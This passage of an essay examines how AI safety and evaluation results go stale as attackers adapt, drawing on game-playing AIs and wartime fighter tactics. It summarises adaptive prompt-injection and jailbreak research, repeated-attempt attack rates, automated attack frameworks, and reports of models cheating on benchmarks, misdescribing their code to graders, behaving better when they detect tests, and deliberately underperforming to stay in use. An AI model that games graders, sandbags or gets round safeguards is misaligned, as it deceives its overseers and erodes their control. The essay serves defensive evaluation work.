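Wang and colleagues accepted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Recent tests in other games gave mixed results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Its developers trained opponents against frozen versions of Solly from different stages of its training. These opponents won about 1.0 unit per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones, so self-play was removing weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that programs trained against an opponent were, in nearly every case, harder to exploit than one trained alone.

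Both results are encouraging, but a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a system is. Solly's opponents used a small network, and stronger opponents might have won more. KataGo had also trained on far more self-play than most systems do.

Results in the strategy game StarCraft II were closer to the Go results. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attackers controlled units that belonged to neither side. When the researchers retrained the victims against these attackers, the victims did not settle on a good strategy, and their normal play got worse. An existing defence called PATROL did better at first, but its performance collapsed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

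### OpenAI's Dota 2 bots

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one "hero". OpenAI began with the one-on-one version. Between 7 and 11 August 2017, its bot beat a series of professionals, including Arteezy (10 games to 0), the former world champion Dendi (2 to 0) and Sumail (6 to 0), who called the bot unbeatable.

OpenAI then let tournament visitors play the bot. They played more than 1,000 games, trying anything that might work. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists three methods that beat the bot.

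- A player could get dozens of the computer-controlled soldiers called creeps to chase them around the map until the bot lost its defensive tower.
- Two cheap items made a player fast enough to kill the bot early, and one more kill won the game.
- A very skilled player could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

The first two methods exploited weaknesses in the bot, while the third was closer to playing well. The bot's invincibility lasted only days, but OpenAI gave no win rate for these games, so nobody can calculate how far its average fell. OpenAI had quickly fixed one earlier weakness. A professional called Pajkatt had won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, which the bot had never encountered in training. OpenAI added that purchase to the practice games, and the bot continued to improve over the next few days.

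OpenAI designed its next test, the Arena, to measure this problem by finding out whether people could reliably beat its five-player system, OpenAI Five. The system had beaten the world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. From 18 to 21 April anyone could play it online. OpenAI switched off the bots' learning, so every team met the same version.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. The 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, sometimes before the main game had begun. Leaving those out gives

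4,075 ÷ (4,075 + 42) = 99.0%

so the abandoned games make little difference to the win rate, although they hide the fact that the humans' share of wins was really 1 in 100 and not 1 in 170.

The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat. One team later won ten games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes this streak to split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack several parts of the map. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, so split-pushing kept it out of the fights it was best at, much as diving attacks did with the Zero.

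Accounts of the other repeat winners conflict. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three more teams won three games in a row. Those teams and the ten-win team would account for 19 wins, leaving 23 for the other 25 winning teams, which is too few. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* mentions only two teams with streaks of three or more, which fits the totals.

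GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. This isn't a fair estimate of what an informed team could do, because it includes only teams that won, some of which may have got lucky once. The ten-win streak is better evidence, because a team winning at the average human rate of 1 in 100 games would essentially never win ten in a row.

The Arena was open for a little over three days, and the average team played fewer than three games. OpenAI then retired the system from competition, so nobody found out whether split-pushing would have spread to other teams or whether further training would have stopped it. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate is a good measure of how it did against people playing it for the first time, but it is a poor guide to how it would have done after a month of play.

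### Libratus, repaired overnight

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, changed while it was competing. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the best professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have. It won by more than $1.7 million in chips.

No computer could work out a strategy for every possible bet, so Libratus started with one that covered only some bet sizes. The professionals looked for sizes that it handled badly. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that after each day's play, a program ranked the gaps the professionals had found and exploited, and the top three were repaired overnight. One of the professionals told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center that whenever they thought they had found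 a weakness, Libratus came up with a way to stop them.

Libratus's designers chose not to have it look for the professionals' mistakes because, as Carnegie Mellon University later explained, a program that changes its play to exploit an opponent creates new weaknesses, which the opponent can exploit by changing style. The repairs instead moved Libratus closer to an equilibrium strategy, which can't lose on average in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, whatever the opponent does. KataGo's developers had no comparable target they could calculate, so they could show it more rings without knowing how many kinds were left.

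The professionals also had a harder job than KataGo's attackers. They had 20 days to find weaknesses by playing hands themselves, and a bet size that worked one day might not work the next. Wang and colleagues could play against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they could pay for the computing time. Part of Libratus's success may come from the professionals' limited access rather than the overnight repairs. Libratus could also recalculate its strategy during a hand when it faced an unfamiliar bet, which would have protected it even without the repairs. To separate these effects, someone would have had to run a copy of Libratus without the repairs against equally good professionals for 20 days.

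## Safety results: safeguards after attackers adapt

Safeguards that stop nearly every attack in a static test often fail when the attacker can study them. The gap between the two results doesn't show how fast safeguards decay, because a tester can run both kinds of test in the same week. Researchers have rarely tested an unchanged safeguard against attacks from a series of known dates. Where they have, the losses range from a few percentage points to most of the malware a filter was supposed to catch. Developers have also made newer models considerably harder to break.

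### One safeguard, two tests

Published safeguards for language models have a record similar to that of KataGo, which beat nearly everyone until somebody trained an opponent against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers with large computing budgets. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

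*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found a smaller gap for AI agents. An agent uses tools such as email or a web browser, so it reads text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in that text, hoping the agent will follow it. The study tested seven defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The agents ran on two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

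The static attackers used fixed texts. The adaptive attackers could watch what the agent did and revise their texts. They knew how each defence worked, apart from any secret credentials, but couldn't see inside the model. For each defence, He and colleagues compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the defences that looked strongest in the static test failed against adaptive attackers up to 50% of the time.

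Part of this rise may come from the choice of cases. Adaptive attacks are expensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, which they picked because the model was vulnerable there, while the static attacks covered 420. We can put a limit on how much this matters. A success rate of 50% on 40 cases means 20 successes, and

20 ÷ 420 = 4.8%

A defence that let through fewer than 4.8% of the static attacks would have failed on less than half of the 40 vulnerable cases, even if all its failures were among them. A rate of 50% against adaptive attackers must therefore be a real increase. The rise in the average rate from 21.7% to 41.8% is less certain. A static rate of 21.7% is about 91 failures, which is more than the 40 cases, so the choice of cases could in principle explain the whole rise. Rerunning the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show whether it does.

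He and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Most of the defences check whether a text looks like an attack rather than whether the agent's next action serves its user, so an unfamiliar attack can get through. The defences that work by training had learned from too narrow a range of attacks, much the same problem KataGo's developers had with rings.

They also built their own defence, which trains the agent to check each action against what the user asked for. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in fewer than 10% of cases. The averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models, which works out at 7 and 9 successes in 240 attacked cases. That is a large improvement, but they also chose the attacks, and another team's attacks might succeed more often.

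### A claim limited to static attacks

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model to respond to a text containing a planted instruction as if the instruction weren't there. On AgentDojo, the method cut the success rate of static attacks, which don't adapt to the defense, from 39.5% to 1.0% against Google's Gemma-4-12B.

The model still completed 83.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% before, so it hadn't become safe by doing less. That check matters because an agent that gives up early is hard to hijack. In the same tests, the PromptGuard 2 filter cut attack success to 16.1%, but agents under attack finished only 42.9% of their users' tasks, compared with 64.0% without it. Over-training can also make a model less capable. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the training for a rival defence, SecAlign++, on another model, attack success fell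 from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of short Python programs fell from 64.6 to 13.4.

Dhouib and colleagues restrict their claim to an attacker who writes the hostile text without reference to the model being defended. They also tried an adaptive attacker, using another team's software. That software improves by learning from its successful attacks, and against most combinations of model and defence it had none. They left these runs out of their results rather than report them as near-perfect protection, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they say it is still an open question whether the defences withstand adaptive attacks.

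They were right to be careful. In the static test on Gemma, 1.1% of attacks succeeded against SecAlign++, about the same as against RAISED, but He and colleagues list a defence from the same family among those that did well in static tests and much worse against adaptive attackers.

Even a static result may hold for only one model. Spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from its instructions, cut attack success on Qwen3.8-27B from 5.8% to 0.9%, as good as RAISED. On Gemma, attacks succeeded slightly more often with Spotlighting (43.9%) than without it (39.5%).

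### Frozen filters and dated attacks

To measure how a safeguard decays over calendar time, someone has to freeze it and run it on attacks in the order people devised them. Static and adaptive tests don't measure this decay because their results aren't tied to dates.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using one month of prompts from early 2023, and tested it on the next nine months. Over that period, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%. But the share it missed, which is what a safety team cares about, rose more than 25-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%.

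Retraining removed almost all of the loss. Piet and colleagues set the detector to raise a false alarm on one harmless prompt in 1,000. At that setting, the frozen version caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and a version retrained weekly caught 99.7%. The retrained version needed no new human labels after the first month. It learned from labels it had produced itself, and did as well as a version that learned from correct labels.

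Retraining the detector on its own classifications worked because the attacks changed slowly and the detector had enough labelled prompts to start with. When it started with only one week of labelled prompts, its false alarm rate didn't get that low. The retrained detector did worse against sudden changes in the attacks. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack that didn't appear in the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the ones that produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which classifies a suspected jailbreak by its effect on a model rather than its wording, caught 51% and 79%, but it was less accurate than the detector on ordinary jailbreaks.

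Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't write jailbreaks to get round it. The rise to 5.5% therefore comes from ordinary changes in the jailbreaks people use, and an attacker trying to beat this detector might have needed far less than nine months. The traffic is also partly simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreak prompts were sampled from 76 real ones that people had posted on a sharing website, weighted by how many votes each had or was gaining on a given day. Nobody knows how often people actually used each one.

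Malware detection has a longer record of this kind of test. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps dating from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them month by month on the next two years. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that were correct, with recall R, the share of malware that the detector caught:

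F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The table gives results for two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. A perfect detector scores 1. Every row except the first is an average over the 24 months.

| Training | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 2014 only, then frozen | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Updated monthly with labels for 1% of new apps | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Updated monthly with labels for 10% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
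| Updated monthly with labels for all | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The top row shows how researchers usually tested such detectors. They split the apps at random, so the detector trained on some apps that were newer than those it was tested on. The score of 0.91 would be a fair estimate if malware didn't change. But malware did change, and the frozen DREBIN caught on average 48% of each month's malware, and the frozen MaMaDroid 20%.

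Labelling 1% of the new apps recovered more than half of what full retraining would have gained for DREBIN. This meant checking 709 apps over two years, which is about nine days' work, since Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can check 80 a day. But the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

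These losses are far larger than the jailbreak detector's, partly because of the detectors themselves. A neural network that used the same information about each app as DREBIN scored 0.64 when frozen, somewhat better than DREBIN and twice MaMaDroid's score. The period was also longer, and malware writers have a financial incentive to evade detectors. But ordinary Android software changed over those years too, which can make a detector less accurate even when no one is trying to evade it. Like a kill ratio for 1943, the scores combine the effect of the opponents' learning with the effects of everything else that was changing.

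### How many tries the attacker gets

The best-known numbers on current models come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety. Some now give attack success by number of attempts, which is much easier to interpret than a single rate.

VentureBeat reports such figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

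The shape of that rise is informative. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have been enough:

1 − 0.822⁸ = 0.79

About a fifth of the cases held out through 200 attempts, though almost none would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. So some cases must be much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts mostly succeed on the easy ones. Assuming independence, as in the earlier example of ten tries, would badly overstate how often repeated attempts succeed against this model, so an assessor needs the success rates measured at each number of attempts. The 200-attempt figures also apply only if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, which is more plausible for some products than for others.

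By June, Anthropic had reported a stronger result for coding. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the rate is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the attacker nearly always fails. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed 56% of the time. On either reading, Opus 4.8's rate was about five times Fable 5's.

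Opus 4.6's 0% followed by those two numbers could mean that protection got worse and then partly recovered, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios in the later tests would produce the same sequence.

Anthropic's other 2026 results are mixed. Anthropic rated Fable 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 on agent safety overall, although the Mythos 5 version of the same model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, shows that the model did somewhat worse than its predecessor on harmful requests in a single message.

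Safety results depend on the set-up as well as the model, so a result from one set-up may not hold in another. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model with two levels of safeguards. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that harmful requests were less successful on its own website, where the model receives standing safety instructions, than when developers used the model directly without such instructions.

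For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran hundreds of thousands of automated attacks against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judging models agreed that it was. All three models resisted most of the attacks. This is a fairer comparison than one between system cards because the same judges graded all three models. However, the attackers were programs from four known families, so the results don't show how well a patient human specialist would do.

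OpenAI's figures show the same trend as the better Anthropic ones. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers around the model, so fewer attacks may succeed against the whole product than against the model alone.

Those percentages mean different things depending on where the jailbreaks came from. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and with its newest automated attackers. Rerunning the old jailbreaks is a static test, useful for catching weaknesses that have come back, while the new attackers are meant to find new ones. The jailbreak score OpenAI published for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 came only from known jailbreaks, and some of the errors were due to the grader.

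According to The Hacker News (2025), automated attackers that targeted the defences under test made Google's baseline protections for Gemini ineffective. Google DeepMind responded by calling for defences at every layer, from the model's training to the hardware it runs on.

The improvements from one model to the next are real, but they come from comparing different systems. They show that developers can build models that are harder to attack, but not that any one model stays hard to attack. The release of Fable 5, for example, did not change how easy Opus 4.8 was to attack.

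### Hours of expert work

The number of attempts is a crude measure, since one thoughtful attempt may accomplish as much as a thousand careless ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, uses time instead. Specialists at the institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, look for a universal jailbreak, which works on harmful requests in general.

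The time skilled attackers needed to defeat the safeguards rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. This is the best evidence that safeguards can improve against attackers who adapt, because these attackers studied the system in front of them and kept going until they succeeded. They still defeated every system they tested, and the protection varied a good deal between companies.

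Experts need several hours to find the first universal jailbreak, but others can then copy it with almost no effort, just as Pelrine could beat KataGo by hand once a program had found the weakness. The several-hour figure also assumes that people do the searching. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so expert hours alone may now overstate the effort an attack takes.

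## Which assumptions fail for learned systems

Attackers can usually learn an AI system's weaknesses faster than Allied pilots learned the Zero's, because they lose little when an attempt fails and anyone can copy one that works. But a developer can change a model overnight if it runs on the developer's own computers, which Mitsubishi couldn't do with a fighter at the front. A model's measured abilities can also rise after testing, unlike the Zero's kill ratio, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. A finding that a model is too weak to be dangerous therefore becomes less reliable over time.

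The comparison with the Zero makes seven assumptions, and each affects the forecast differently.

### That the system stays fixed

Mitsubishi changed the Zero during the war, but weak engines limited how much it could improve. A new version of the engine, which first flew in a Zero in July 1941, raised power from 940 to 1,130 horsepower. The production model that used it was only about 7 mph faster and had nearly 620 miles less range, a serious drawback for pilots flying from Rabaul to Guadalcanal and back. The designers later tried injecting water and methanol into the engine of a version with self-sealing wing tanks, but this didn't produce the extra power, and that version got no further than one prototype. Advice that a Wildcat pilot received in 1942 was therefore still mostly good in 1944.

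Many AI models are hosted on the developer's computers, so the developer can change a model, or the filters around it, at any time. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and two days later Anthropic was already referring to the "initial version" of one of its safeguards. By the release of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than at Fable 5's launch, though it still kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

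Users can mistake a change in the filters for a change in the model. When Fable 5 returned in July after an export ban, users complained that it had become less capable. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that outside testers found the cause in a day. The weights were the same, but a filter was sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic later published a measurement of such an effect for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A result for "Fable 5.1" can therefore depend on two models and a filter, and Anthropic could change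 any of them without changing the name.

A developer can also withdraw a hosted model. Government directives have already led to the withdrawal of some Fable and Mythos models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

Developers can't do any of this to open weights, which anyone can download. They can publish a better version, but the old copies stay on other people's computers. Anyone who has the weights can also leave out the developer's filters, which are separate programs, and retrain the model to refuse less. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described attackers using older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards "are easy to overcome" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

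A safety result for a hosted model may last longer than the Zero's advantage did if the developer keeps fixing the weaknesses attackers find. The next update may also make the result wrong, by making the model safer or less safe. The safeguards in a copy of an open-weight model never improve by themselves, and every weakness found in it remains for as long as people keep the file.

### That trials are costly

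Thach could test the weave safely against O'Hare, but to find out whether it worked against Zeros, he had to risk his life and his wingmen's lives. A pilot who chose the wrong tactic in combat often had no chance to try another, and the Navy couldn't ask a squadron to test a manoeuvre against real Zeros 10,000 times.

An attacker can do that with a language model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) If an attempt uses 2,000 tokens of prompt and gets 1,000 tokens of answer, it costs

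2,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 + 1,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.056

so 10,000 attempts cost $560. Attacks on agents that work for hours cost far more than this, and attacks on a small open model cost less.

Attackers can also start over, because a model normally has no record of an earlier conversation, whereas a Zero pilot who survived an ambush remembered it. Loui said that in the worst case attackers open a new session and "try, try again", and that this had worked well enough for many of them.

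Attackers can now leave trial and error to software. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported a rise in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of a break-in by itself. Compared with human attackers who lack such tools, the NCSC said, these programs work faster, search exhaustively, learn from their failures at once, and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

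The NCSC was describing attacks on companies' computers, not on an AI model's safeguards. But both kinds of attack involve trying many things and keeping what works, so the same kind of automation should help attackers with both.

Hosting gives the developer some ways to make trials harder again, such as limiting requests, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. The NCSC noted that current frameworks are easy to detect because they produce so much activity, though future ones may be quieter. It also mentioned illegal resellers of access to hosted models, who presumably make losing an account less of a problem. None of these defences works against someone practising on a downloaded model, because the developer never sees the failures.

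AI evaluation results should become outdated faster than the Zero's kill ratio did, because attempts are so easy to make that one attacker may make more in a weekend than all the others made in the previous six months.

### That lessons spread slowly

More than six months passed between O'Hare's mock attacks and the Navy's new manual. Each pilot also had to practise the weave, as Thach discovered at Midway when Macomber couldn't fly it.

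With AI, much of the skill is in the software, and people can copy software without understanding it. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in, without specifying which services to examine or how to survey the network. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to a database through an input such as a web form.

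The frameworks have spread too. Many began as tools for defenders to test their own systems. The NCSC named Artex as the one attracting the most attention and listed five others. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, and attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October. Someone who downloads Artex gets most of the skill of the people who wrote it, whereas a pilot in 1942 couldn't fly the weave well just from reading a description.

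A copied attack works best against an identical target. Every unaltered copy of an open model has the same weights, so a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards will usually work on any other copy that runs with the same settings. It is much less certain to work on a different model. The program that beat KataGo won few games against other Go programs, although people who understood the method could adapt it.

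In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that would get language models to tell tests from real conversations. Questions that worked very well on one model could do little better than chance on another. These questions weren't attacks, but they show that wording tuned to one model can lose much of its effect on the next. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a published jailbreak will work unchanged on a different model, or that one that fails will still fail after a person or a program has rewritten it.

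Repairs to a hosted model also spread quickly. If a developer trains a filter to catch a new jailbreak, the update protects every user at once, whereas Mitsubishi had to build an improved fighter and ship it across the Pacific. Open models are more like the Zero because each organisation that runs one has to install the new version, and some never will.

Attacks on copies of the same model spread faster than wartime tactics did. If the model is hosted and the developer is watching, the defence can recover faster too.

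### That weaknesses are few, physical and lasting

Allied pilots could learn the Zero's main weaknesses in an afternoon. The most useful to them was that its ailerons were stiff at high speed, which helped American pilots escape. This was hard for Mitsubishi to fix. It had at one stage fitted small tabs that made the ailerons easier to move, but then found that pilots with lighter controls could overstress the wings in violent manoeuvres, so it left the tabs off later models.

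Nobody can write a similar list for a learned system. KataGo's developers trained it to handle one kind of ring, but attackers found other rings and then an unrelated trick with two stones. Language models behave in far more ways than a Go program does, and each new version tends to have a different mix of faults. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or report unfinished work as finished. But it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An attacker who pretends to have permission might therefore do better against the newer model.

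A low cheating rate on a benchmark may also apply to fewer situations than it seems to. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Fable 5.2 on a benchmark that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, and hardly at all in most of the benchmark's environments. In the runs that the grader marked as cheating, the model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code did. It also exploited a known loophole in a separate programming task. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 gives false accounts and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that only its behaviour in recognisable traps has improved sharply.

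A tester can get a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain by counting how often the same ones turn up. Suppose, in an invented example, that 40 successful attacks used 12 different weaknesses, and that 9 of the 12 turned up only once. A standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next successful attack will use a new weakness at

9 ÷ 40 = 22.5%

If every weakness had turned up several times, the estimate would be zero. The rule assumes that attackers keep searching in the same way, so it can't predict what a new method will find.

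The Zero's losses from opponents learning its weaknesses should have levelled off once pilots knew the short list. An AI system's results may instead decline in steps, and a year without a decline can be mistaken for safety. Retraining may also remove any one weakness, so the success or failure of a known attack is a poor guide to how vulnerable the system is.

### That the system's own strength is constant

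A better pilot could get more out of a Zero, but only up to the limits of its engine and wings. Even Dunn's correction to the San Diego tests raised the estimated top speed by only about 6%.

An AI model with fixed weights has no such obvious limit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement that people can make after a model's main training:

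- giving it tools, such as a web browser
- prompting it better
- adding scaffolding
- having it produce several answers and choosing the best
- generating better data for further training

These help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, g. If a developer trained the original model with an amount of computing power C, then g is the number for which

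performance with the improvement, at C = performance without it, at g × C

Most of the improvements reviewed had a g above 5, meaning they raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some had a g above 20. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Suppose a laboratory's safety review concludes that a model would need three times as much training compute to do some dangerous task. An improvement with a g of 5 on that task would use up that margin without any change to the original training.

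The review is three years old, and it estimated these gains from published results rather than new experiments. Developers now train models to use tools from early on, so the same additions may improve today's models less. But attackers now have far better tools to add.

Evidence from 2026 points the same way, but most of it isn't expressed as a multiplier. Li and colleagues found that asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best questions for each, understated some models' ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Old models also scored higher when Epoch AI reran them with better scaffolding. Loui said that a sophisticated harness (another name for scaffolding) could turn even an easily available open model into a powerful hacking tool.

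Until now, the most dangerous attackers have differed from others in the techniques they ask a model for. Anthropic expects scaffolding to distinguish them instead, because it lets attackers chain the stages of an attack together without human help. Its example is an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, which scored the maximum of 100 on its risk scale.

Some evidence points the other way. The NCSC found that the tools used by the frameworks gave attackers no new capability, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Attackers could, however, work more quickly, cheaply and persistently. A test of whether a model can break into a poorly protected server would show no change, but a count of how many such servers it can break into for $1,000 might show a very large one.

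If a model's weights are fixed, the best performance that known methods can get from it can rise over time but can't fall, because people find new methods and keep the old ones. A finding that the model can do something dangerous therefore holds for as long as the weights stay the same. Failing to get the model to do it only shows that nobody has done so yet, and this evidence gets weaker with every improvement in tools. Likewise, the best known attack on a fixed safeguard can get stronger but not weaker. A model found to have low capability may therefore perform better later, whereas the Zero's record would lead an evaluator to expect a measured strength to fade.

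### That the system behaves the same when tested

The captured Zero flew somewhat slower at San Diego than it should have because the testers were gentle with its engine. The aircraft had no way to detect that it was being tested.

AI models often can. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions about it, for example whether the output would go to a user or to someone scoring it. The model's score for a record is

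P(eval) = number of "evaluation" answers ÷ number of questions

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The 12 models tested had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest tested model had a higher AUROC than its older ones.

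*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six models as they read prompts, without asking them whether they were being evaluated. In every model, the classifier could distinguish evaluation prompts from real-use prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. But peralice found a large effect in Fable 5.2. Adding one line to a tempting task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the model's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57%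 to 53%. This result comes from a few days' work on one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference. Still, the two models came out only about ten weeks apart, so older findings that recognition makes little difference may not hold for the newest models.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a broader but vaguer figure from Anthropic's own audit. Investigators examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during simulated situations. In 43% of them, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, they judged that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the choices changed, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious, since a model might behave better because it knows it is being watched, or worse because it knows that nothing in a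 simulation has real consequences.

Capability results can also be misleading if a model deliberately does badly. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and underperformed to stay in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

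Researchers can sometimes correct for a model that behaves differently in tests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have for open-weight models but seldom for hosted ones.

If a fixed model behaves better in tests than in use, the gap exists from the day of release and needn't grow. The gap makes the first result too favourable but doesn't make it decay faster. The Zero's starting ratio of 12 to 1 was also too favourable, and correcting it removed much of the later fall.

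### That opponents change only in knowledge

This assumption was already false for the Zero, because from 1943 American pilots had new fighters and better fighter direction as well as better tactics.

AI attackers are getting new equipment too, over months rather than years. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported at the time that nobody had yet seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of software fixes. In early November officials were still saying much the same, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November Chismon and two colleagues reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Incident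 reports take time to arrive and interpret, which may be why the rise became clear only after two months. An assessor who waits for reports of real attacks will often detect such a rise late.

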